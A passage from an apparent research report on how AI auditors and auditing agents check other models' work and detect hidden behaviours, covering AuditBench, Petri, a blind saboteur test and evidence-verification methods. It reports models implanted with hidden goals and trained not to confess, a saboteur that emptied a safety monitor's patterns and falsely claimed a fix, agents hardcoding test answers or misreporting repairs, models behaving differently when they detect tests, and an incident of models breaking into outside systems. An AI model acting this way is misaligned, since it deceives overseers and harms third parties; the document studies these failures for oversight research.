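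The auditors' instructions also differed. For office work, the auditor without tools had a short prompt with instructions to look for errors, inconsistencies and failures in the execution. The auditor with tools had a much longer prompt, with instructions to judge the result rather than the method and to accept other ways of reaching the same goal. Those instructions alone could reduce false alarms, and GPT-5-mini's largest improvement on presentations was in its false alarm rate, which fell from 67% to 29%. The inspection surely helped, but we can't tell from the published scores how much of the gain came from it.

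Most of the benchmark's labels are sound. People labelled the deep search answers and checked the labels that scripts produced for the other two domains. The wide search labels came from a vote among six models, so an auditor may score well on them by making the same mistakes as those models. Wide search has few trajectories, but it makes up one-seventh of the average score.

### More checks and more reasoning

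Shi and colleagues also raised the maximum number of turns for the DeepSeek-V3.2 auditor, and its F1 rose on every kind of work they tried. Most of the gain came from the first few extra turns, but presentations and text documents continued to benefit from longer audits, probably because the auditor has to navigate a document to find the relevant part.

Extra reasoning improved scores less reliably. GPT-5-mini with tools averaged 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3 without its extended reasoning mode and 77.1 with it. An auditor that reasons longer may still not open the right file, and it can use the extra reasoning to justify a misreading.

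More kinds of input didn't always help either. An auditor of office work could read a screenshot, a text description of everything on the screen, or both. Using both worked best for spreadsheets, but a screenshot alone worked best for text documents.

The software that runs the loop also affected the scores. A second version required the auditor to write out its reasoning and next action at every step. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on presentations rose from 83.1 to 95.2, but GPT-5-mini's score on wide search fell from 65.9 to 51.1, almost 10 points below its score without tools. A developer therefore can't assume that a gain from tools measured in one system will carry over to another.

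### Where tools made little difference

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, studied a different job, in which the auditor picks the better of two answers. Their system first uses a model to identify the kind of text. It then runs a web fact-checker, a code checker or a maths checker, and gives the results to a model that makes the choice. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an auditor without tools. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and versions of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the contrast between tasks is still useful. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

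| Task and ordinary auditor | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On the factual answers, a better prompt helped almost as much as the tools. The detailed prompt had GPT-4o write its own answer before comparing the two, which may have brought out facts from its training. The system with tools used its own final prompt for nearly all its verdicts and fell back on the ordinary auditor for at most 2.2% of the pairs in these tests, so the 80% is not the result of adding tools to the detailed prompt. Combining that prompt with search results might have done better than either alone.

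On the programming problems, the detailed prompt did not make up for being unable to run the code. All the ordinary auditors did worse than chance, choosing the correct program 26% to 42% of the time. Each pair contained a reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the auditors preferred GPT-4's style because it resembled their own. The code checker gave the auditor a reason to overrule that preference. If they are right, some of the gain comes from how the pairs were built, since the ordinary auditors might have scored closer to 50% without the difference in style.

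Tools gave mixed results on maths problems. One hard set contained only school-level word problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Tools improved some auditors on this set, but agreement with the correct answer stayed at about 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt beat every version with tools. This may be because a calculator is little help if the auditor sets up the wrong sum. On another set of maths problems, the system with tools did better than the detailed prompt.

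Tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple programming tasks, where the GPT-4 auditors were already more than 97% accurate. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code introduced new errors. The auditors made so few mistakes without tools that even a small number of bad test results would add more errors than the tools could remove. The loss was under 2 points on general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for. The system did not use the tools in 74% of those cases.

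The researchers then read 30 of the system's failures. In 9, it had picked the wrong tool, for example by checking the facts in a pair where the right answer was to refuse a dangerous request. In 18, the auditor was wrong both with and without tools.

You et al. also found no general advantage when they compared scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, three benchmarks in which an auditor picks the better of two answers. The first four systems below use tools, Multi-Agent Verification uses a panel of models that check different aspects, and the last three reason about the answers without tools or a panel.

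| System | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| RRM | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

TIR-Judge, a model trained to run code while it judges, came first on two benchmarks and near the top on the third. The other tool-using systems usually scored lower than the models that only reasoned. But the eight systems use various small models with different training, and some scores come from the original papers while others come from new runs by You and colleagues. The comparison therefore can't show how adding or removing tools would affect any one model, which is what Shi and colleagues tested.

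The tasks differ as well. In AJ-Bench, the deciding fact is often on a web page or in a changed file. In the three preference benchmarks, the question and the two answers usually contain most of what an auditor needs, and You et al. accept that such pairs only partly test an auditor's ability to seek evidence. The results are compatible because tools can supply missing facts but don't make a model a better judge of prose or argument.

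### Deciding when to look

A developer can decide whether an auditor needs tools by asking which fact would change the verdict and where that fact is. If the fact is in the report, the auditor needs no tools. If it is in a known source, a program can attach that source in advance, which avoids the risk that a search fails to find it, as happened with some of the political claims. An auditor needs its own tools when nobody can say beforehand which page, file or test will settle the matter.

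You et al. describe several ways to decide when an auditor should use a tool. Some systems follow a fixed rule, such as sending all calculations to a solver. Others start with the text alone and search only if the evidence looks weak. More flexible systems use each result to choose the next check, or create new evidence by writing a test or running the program under review.

The second method takes less work than checking everything, but it depends on the auditor detecting gaps in its own knowledge. A trial with 312 patients looks ordinary, so an auditor that searches only when a claim seems doubtful may never open the paper. For claims like this, it is safer to have the software require the auditor to open the source behind every cited figure.

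Each check also takes time and costs money, and the delays add up when one check has to wait for the result of another. A delay of several minutes may be acceptable before a company relies on a research report, but it is a bigger problem in training, where a model may need thousands of verdicts.

### Tools and isolation together

In AJ-Bench, auditors judged other agents' trajectories in a separate session, both with and without tools. The benchmark therefore varies the auditor's tools while keeping the auditor isolated. Khullar and colleagues' experiment varied the context instead, and the model had no tools.

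Neither Shi and colleagues nor You and colleagues report an experiment that gives the same model the same work in both shared and isolated contexts, with and without tools in each. Until someone runs one, the gains from isolation and from tools can't simply be added. Tools might remove much of the benefit of isolation, because even the model that wrote the code would find a failed test hard to explain away. Or they might leave the model's bias toward its own work in place, if a model that trusts its work runs fewer tests or chooses easier ones.

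## How well do AI agents audit a whole model?

In the tests described so far, an auditor judged a piece of work, such as a report, a patch or a spreadsheet. Developers also want to know whether a model has a hidden or undesirable tendency, such as inventing citations or sabotaging its developer's work. No page or file can show this, so the auditor has to question the model, known as the target, and infer from its replies whether it has the tendency.

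The target now takes the place of Ω, the part of the previous section's checking loop that responds to the auditor's actions. This makes the evidence harder to trust, because a target may behave well when it detects a test or deny the tendency when the auditor asks about it.

An audit that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If a target model shows a tendency in 1% of the relevant conversations, an auditor that holds 100 of them has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). And if the tendency appears only with one kind of user, and the auditor never plays that kind of user, more conversations won't reveal it.

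To measure how often auditors succeed, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a behaviour into a model and ask an auditor to find it. In a 2025 game, Anthropic taught a model about errors in the reward models that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. People can play each game only once because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent from the same state as often as they like.

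### Anthropic's three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three agents that do different parts of an audit.

The investigator looks for a hidden goal without being told what it might be. It can chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the target's internal activity. In one run, it guessed from the internal activity that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the target. Anthropic tested the investigator on the game that the four human teams had played. A single investigator solved it 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

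Repetition alone could explain a gain of that size. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The outer agent still has to pick the right finding out of the false leads, and investigators that fixate on the same wrong idea are not independent.

The evaluation agent receives the name of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This agent has an easier job because, like the auditors that checked one stated requirement at a time, it knows what to look for.

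The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a target to bring out worrying behaviour. It uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so this result depends partly on the reader.

Anthropic's researchers developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it. They took steps to avoid tailoring it to that game, but they warn that the results may be unrepresentative, so an investigator might do worse than 13% or 42% on a new target. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor, and vice versa.

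### AuditBench

The investigator won that game mainly by using interpretability tools and searching the training data, but one target can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some targets flatter every user. Others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

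The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some targets on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many targets then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them again to stop. One method had the target imitate answers with the confession edited out. The other, KTO, also treated the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it produced fewer confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 targets.

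The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. Another model checked whether any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

Every set included ordinary chat. Most of the others added one of these tools:

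- Prefilling makes the target begin its answer with words that the agent chooses.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Text completion has the target continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation.
- Steering changes the target's internal activity while it answers, for example towards honesty.
- Other interpretability tools turn the target's internal activity into words or lists of topics.

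The researchers also built batch versions of the first three. In these, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all on the target and returns the results to the agent.

| Added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
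| Batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These averages combine very different results for different targets. With batch text completion, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups trained on documents. Given the tool's overall average, that implies only about 31% for the targets trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues a raw passage, so part of this tool's success probably comes from recovering the training data.

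The hardest targets had been trained on conversations and trained with KTO not to confess. The agent averaged 22.2% success on them, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Tools that read or change a target's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by more than 3 points on both groups with KTO training. Testing these tools only on the easy targets would therefore have overstated their usefulness.

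Two features of the evaluation make the agents look better than they would in a real audit. First, an audit counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong ones. The figures are therefore a kind of recall, reported without a false-alarm rate. An agent auditing a harmless model under the same rules would also return ten guesses, and the developer would have no answer key to check them against. Second, Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 targets, and the published results include the six behaviours those targets had, a milder version of the overlap in Anthropic's investigator tests.

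### Useful tools that don't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. They ran it on a fixed set of inputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made ten guesses from the output alone. In a second test, a model that knew the implanted behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

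The agent often leaves a good tool unused or uses it badly. In two-thirds of the audits where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. With prefilling, it often made the target begin its reply with words the target would probably have chosen anyway, which reveals little. The batch versions reduce this problem because the helper model supplies the variety.

Misleading output can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing system, had already held with the target had a similar effect. When the agent could read them, it questioned the target itself about a third as often. It identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified a concern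 for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Overall, it did slightly worse with the summaries, at 30.9%.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. An interpretability tool showed that the target's internal activity concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target became peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

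When an agent did follow up on a tool's output, its results could improve greatly. The target that favours people from Anthropic almost never showed this bias in ordinary chat. With batch user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

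In the benchmark of agent trajectories, most errors involving tools also came from misreading or misjudging the tool's output. Auditing a whole model adds the problem of thinking of the right hypothesis. For example, it is easy to check whether a target favours Anthropic staff once someone has suggested it.

### Petri's auditor and judge

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source system that splits an audit between two models. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test an AI adviser that discovers it will soon receive harmful new orders. The auditor model plays the user, invents the scenario's tools and files, and writes the tools' outputs. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, including deception of the user and self-preservation.

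(In this report's terms both models are auditors, since the judge gives a verdict on the evidence that the other one gathers.)

The judge has a fixed context and no tools. It must quote the relevant passages before it writes its summary, and Anthropic reports that this requirement greatly reduced invented details. A reader can check the quotations against the transcript, so the verdict is grounded in the sense used earlier.

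A judge can establish from a transcript that the target made a false statement or switched off a monitor in the scenario, but not that it would do the same in real use, because the auditor invented the files and tool results. In some scenarios, models tried to report a company to outsiders even though the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models respond partly to the story's narrative pattern. The judge also can't score a tendency that the auditor never brought out.

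The auditor can influence the result in other ways. Early versions asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", which tested whether the target would take a hint rather than whether it would act on its own. Anthropic improved the instructions but describes the balance as imperfect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts.

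Anthropic's original validation mostly compared judges with one another by having five models score the same transcripts. In preliminary tests, a judge's two scores for the same transcript had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. These comparisons measure consistency, not accuracy. Anthropic advises researchers to review a sample of transcripts by hand and to use the scores only to compare models.

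Later versions have focused mainly on realism, because a target that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 scenarios. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how often a judge mistakes an audit for real use when it sees the audit beside a genuine transcript. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for cheating on coding tasks. The targets still cheated about as often as before, perhaps because recognising the test made little difference to their cheating, or because the improved audits were still too easy to recognise.

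Better wording of individual messages does less to make audits realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* attributes most of the remaining problem to the plot of the audit and the harmful nature of the scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute extended Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish that runs the target with its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that people outside Anthropic will see Petri's results as neutral.

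### A blind test with saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a Petri audit against known answers. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the lists of patterns the monitor searched for and reported that it had fixed the problem.

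Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each harmless model less than a 50% chance.

The automated part did much worse alone. Its overall report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but the system lost the evidence when it combined the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, almost the same as for a model with no sabotage. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

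Combining separate investigations helped Anthropic's investigator but hurt here, probably largely because the methods of combining them differed. A rare act of sabotage is strong evidence even if the other 2,099 conversations show none, so a summary has to preserve the extreme cases. Treutlein and colleagues also report that the harmless versions misbehaved more than the public Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing average scores with the public model's would have exposed all three saboteurs.

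The saboteurs in this test had not learned to hide, and some wrote out their intention to sabotage Anthropic. The test included only five models. It provides good evidence that a person using Petri can catch obvious sabotage, but little evidence about whether they could catch a saboteur that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

### Implanted behaviours and real ones

Researchers implant behaviours in a model so that they know what an audit should find. When a model's tendencies come from ordinary training, nobody has a complete list of them, so nobody can count how many an audit missed.

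Implanted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which narrow extra training of this kind changed a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A tendency that emerges gradually over a long training process may be spread more widely and leave no such trace. But some implanted behaviours could be harder to find than natural ones, because AuditBench's targets were trained not to confess and a real model may not have been. Auditors' average success rate was 51.3% on AuditBench's easiest group of targets and 22.2% on its hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference comes from the training method. Nobody knows which group a future model would resemble more closely.

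The answer key can also be incomplete. Llama 3.3 70B already had quirks before the researchers changed it. If an agent reports one of those, AuditBench counts it as a wrong guess, even though the quirk is real.

Incidents in 2026 provided a rare check on auditing outside these games. Four Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found that the models had misread evidence that the internet was real and had pursued the task recklessly. The company had reported milder forms of both behaviours before, but its pre-release audits had not warned of anything this severe. Those audits had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and had no permitted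 solution.

There was no transcript of such an exercise, so a better judge would not have closed that gap. Even a transcript might not have been enough. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic has since added an exercise of this kind to its tests. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the 30% rate doesn't measure how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation and act the same way.

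## How can an auditor's evidence be checked?

A grounded verdict comes with its evidence, but that evidence can be faulty. You et al. list several ways an auditor that gathers its own evidence can go wrong before it reaches a verdict. It can target the wrong claim, retrieve a weak source or misread a tool's output, and the verdict may still look well supported.

An auditor can cite a real page and still fail to check a claim properly. Suppose the claim is that a trial enrolled 312 patients. The auditor could confirm that the cited paper exists and concerns the right drug, then approve the claim without checking the enrolment figure. It could find 312 in a news article that copied the number from the research agent's report. Or it could open the paper and mistake the number of people screened for the number enrolled.

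### Checks that never ran and checks that showed too little

An auditor can also report a check it never ran. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a checklist for finding missing checks in an agent's log. The reader traces each price, date or measurement back to a retrieval, then looks for checks that the task required but the agent skipped. If an auditor claims to have read the methods section of a drug trial paper but the log shows no call that opened the paper, the reader can reject the claim without knowing anything about drug trials.

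A real check that doesn't support the conclusion is harder to notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between what an agent did and the broader result it reports. In one case, an agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for likely errors, and kept only the line of output with the number of files checked (236) and the time taken (144 milliseconds). That line shows that the linter ran, but not what it found.

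In a test described in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent ran a test that happened to succeed before the fault came back, then reported the fault as resolved. Programs that checked the actual outcome rejected all 11 reports. These agents were reporting on their own repairs, but an auditor that tests a system only once could make the same mistake.

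Opening sources also exposes the auditor to prompt injection, which is text placed in a web page or file to influence any model that reads it. A fresh context doesn't prevent this, because the text arrives through the auditor's own tools. You et al. recommend limiting what those tools can do. That reduces the damage the auditor can cause, but the text could still sway its verdict.

### The same verdict for different reasons

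Repeating an audit is a poor way to check its evidence, because an auditor can give the same verdict every time for different reasons. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this with two simulated workplace applications, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote "career vision statements". Four models, ranging from a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, wrote 320 texts for 80 invented employees. The same four models then audited all the texts.

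For each text, an auditor answered a list of yes-or-no questions and gave a reason for each answer. It audited each text 90 times, at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible, for a total of 115,200 audits.

On average, repeated runs gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. To compare the reasons, a program extracted the main number, quotation or statement from each one and grouped those that were nearly identical in meaning. The stability of the reasons is

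R = 100 × (runs in the largest group) / (all runs)

The results varied widely between questions:

| Question | Stability of reasons |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement within its word limit? | 30% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is its headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

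For the first question, the most common word count appeared in only about 17 of 90 runs. An auditor might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. The verdict could be right, since both counts are under 200, but at least one count must be wrong. A reader who saw only one run would have no reason to doubt its count.

Reasons that change between runs are less worrying for the question about tone, because one run might cite the word "transform" and another "lead", and both could be good evidence of an action-oriented statement. The program also grouped reasons strictly, so it may have counted some rewordings as different reasons.

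The experiment doesn't establish Shergadwala's suggestion that auditors invent evidence to justify a verdict they have already reached. It measured consistency, not accuracy, and the auditors' reply format put the reason before the answer. But the word counts alone support his practical proposal to have code check anything with an exact answer, such as a length, a file format or a required phrase. The language model would then judge only what code can't, such as tone and meaning.

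### Models search and programs calculate

A program can count words on its own, but for other exact checks it must first be given the right numbers. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses language models to decide where to look and fixed programs to do the arithmetic and apply the rules.

Their system, AuditFlow, audits company accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its accounting concept, period and unit. One of its three rules is that a total must equal the sum of its parts. A model chooses which total to check. The program then looks up the reported total v and its parts vᵢ, each with a weight wᵢ that determines whether to add or subtract it, and flags a violation if

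|v − Σ wᵢvᵢ| > 0.01

For example, a hypothetical company that reports total assets of 500, with parts of 300 and 190, should have reported 490. The other two rules cover negative numbers where none are allowed and breakdowns that don't match their totals.

Two auditors search each filing, one starting from the accounting rules and the other from the reported figures. If they disagree, a third sends them back with feedback. The software also refuses an auditor's report until every required check has returned a result, which normally prevents an auditor from claiming a check it never ran. (An auditor that runs out of its allotted steps can still skip this requirement.)

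Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 known violations. A correct audit needed the right verdict, the right reported figure and the right expected figure:

| System | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| AuditFlow with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% |
| Fixed checks without a language model | 86.7% |
| Single agent | 68.6% |

The language models added only one percentage point to what the fixed checks achieved alone. In an earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-5.5 on 67 cases, correct audits fell from 55 to 12 without those checks. The output was invalid in 24 of the 67 cases, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the whole drop.

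The tools also helped general coding agents, which can write their own checking programs. On 100 structurally difficult cases, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 83 correct answers to 91, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra improved from 85 to 93. Neither agent solved any of the seven cases that involved breakdowns.

The main test favours the fixed checks because a rule engine had recorded the 1,000 violations, and AuditFlow's programs implement parts of the same rules. The test included no compliant filings, so it can't show how often the system raises false alarms.

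### What fixed checks miss

A fixed check can find only the faults that its rules cover. Wang and colleagues tried a narrow and a broader version of the check for negative numbers on 300 cases. They also varied whether the auditors could report a violation that the programs had not flagged:

| Model and version of the check | Programs decide | Auditors may add violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, narrow | 69.7% | 84.3% |
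| Claude Sonnet 4.6, broader | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, narrow | 68.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, broader | 80.0% | 77.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up for most of what the narrow check missed, while Qwen3.6-27B made the results worse. Broadening the check helped both models and left less for their judgement to add. But every filing contained a violation, so the test could not penalise an auditor for accusing a compliant company. In real use, letting auditors add violations would probably do more harm than these figures suggest.

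A program's "ok" can also be misleading. AuditFlow's check of totals skips any total with a missing part, doesn't report what it skipped, and returns "ok" if it finds no violation among the rest. The requirement to run every check therefore doesn't guarantee that the program tested the figure in question. A separate "could not evaluate" result would fix this.

Agreement between the two auditors can be misleading for a similar reason. AuditFlow combines their reports into a trust score, which reaches 0.9975 when both report a negative number where none is allowed. But both have run the same program, so a bug in it could make both reports wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that the score is not a calibrated probability of being right.

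In a small simulation, a rule-based source checker scored citations by age, web domain and signs of conspiracy content. The test set included about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones. The checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated, so its precision was 100% but its recall was 37%. Fabricated health claims often passed because they lacked the obvious warning signs that the rules covered. The experimenter wrote the fakes by hand, so the figures don't show how well the checker would do on real citations.

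*ProofPatch* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. The task was to find formal statements that didn't match the informal originals. The formal statements were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Evidence from Lean's checking program flagged 85 statements and was right about roughly 75 of them, but it found only 8.1% of all mismatches, while a language model found 87.2%. Letting the strictest formal evidence overrule the model changed seven verdicts and improved five.

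On graduate-level statements, only 40 of the model's 78 flags were correct. The formal evidence produced just eight flags, and seven were correct. A developer can therefore give a lot of weight to a failed check if the rule is sound. A pass shows only that the work has none of the faults the rule covers, so the model still has to examine everything that passes.

### An audit of one claim

The following audit combines fixed checks with a model's judgement. A research agent wrote that a trial enrolled 312 patients, but the paper it cites reports that 312 people were screened and 213 enrolled.

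The software first writes the brief from a template: "Does the cited paper support this sentence? Quote the words that decide the question." It attaches the sentence, the paragraph around it and the citation, but leaves out the agent's remark that it has already confirmed the enrolment figure. This keeps the agent's conclusion from influencing the auditor, but it doesn't ensure that the right claim is audited. For example, an audit of the enrolment figure won't help a user who needs to know how many patients completed the trial.

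Next, the auditor opens the paper itself, and the software stores the text the auditor receives, with the address and date. The auditor can now discover that a link is dead, that the citation leads to another trial, or that the agent attached an unrepresentative passage. But it may open an early draft with different figures, or read only the abstract. The page may also contain text meant to influence the auditor. Storing the page lets someone else find these problems later, but doesn't prevent them.

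The auditor then returns the quotation "312 people were screened and 213 were enrolled." A program searches the stored page for those exact words, ignoring spacing and line breaks. If the auditor has invented the sentence or changed a number, the search fails. The auditor can still quote a real sentence that is the wrong one, such as a sentence about the initial population of 312 adults. The program can make that mistake less likely by showing the auditor every sentence in the paper that contains 312 or 213 before the auditor decides.

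The auditor now chooses between "supported", "contradicted" and "not settled". The right verdict here is "contradicted". If the auditor could open only the abstract, and the abstract gave no enrolment figure, it could answer "not settled" instead of guessing. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly instructs auditors to answer "unverified", with a reason, whenever they can't run the decisive check.

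*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that auditors often chose a side on claims with mixed evidence, even when their instructions allowed them not to. When they had to list the evidence before deciding, they listed the evidence against their verdict for most of these claims and gave the verdict anyway. Software can catch some of these errors by sending a case to a person if the auditor lists evidence on both sides but returns "supported". It can't catch a misreading, such as when an auditor quotes the right sentence but takes "screened" to mean "enrolled".

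Throughout the audit, the software logs the brief, the model's version, every tool call and its result, the stored page, the quotation and the verdict. The auditor doesn't write this log, so it can't add a check that never happened. A second party can repeat the quotation search and get the same result, then read the page and decide whether the verdict follows. They should check the logged steps instead of running the model again.

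Even with a complete log, a reader can't confirm that the quotation caused the verdict. The log also leaves out any evidence the auditor never looked for, such as a published correction to the paper.

### What should change a verdict

Suppose the research agent replies to the auditor that 312 describes the trial's initial population, that most readers will understand this, and that a footnote would be enough. The paper still reports that 213 people enrolled, however reasonable the reply may sound.

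*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post, describes an experiment that tested whether such replies work. It used 150 cases about purchasing, access to systems and disclosing a model's weaknesses. In each case, the producer had some evidence for its decision but not enough to meet one requirement of the policy. The auditor gave a first verdict, the producer usually replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

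In 12% of cases, an auditor that had first objected changed its verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats", even though the producer gave no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polished explanations as evidence reduced this to 4%. When the producer could not reply, the auditor wrongly accepted none of 25 cases. This sample is small, but if the true rate had also been 12%, the chance of seeing no wrong acceptances would have been only about 4%.

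The failures that remained after the reminder were all in the disclosure cases, especially where the producer could read the auditor's full reasoning and respond to the point the auditor had left open. A developer could show the producer only the objection, such as "the cited paper doesn't support the enrolment figure", but this would make it harder for the producer to point out a real mistake in the audit.

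The post proposes a rule for changing a verdict. If the auditor objects that a requirement lacks support, the objection stands until the producer supplies evidence that meets it or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The post also raises problems with this rule. A better argument about the same facts should sometimes change an auditor's mind, and it isn't always clear what counts as new evidence.

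For the enrolment claim, the rule could allow any evidence that a second party can check. If the agent cites a corrected version of the paper, the auditor should open it, store it and repeat the audit. If the agent points to a table the auditor overlooked in the stored paper, that should count too, even though the document isn't new. An argument about what the paper means by "enrolled" should change the verdict only if the auditor can quote a passage that supports that meaning. If the agent only repeats its explanation of why 312 is a reasonable figure, the verdict should stay the same.

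## Which features of the auditor change its verdict?

The verdict on the 312 patients should depend only on what the cited paper contains, but it also depends on which model does the audit and on irrelevant features, such as the order of two reports or a report's tone. A researcher can measure such an effect by keeping the evidence fixed, changing one feature and counting how many verdicts change.

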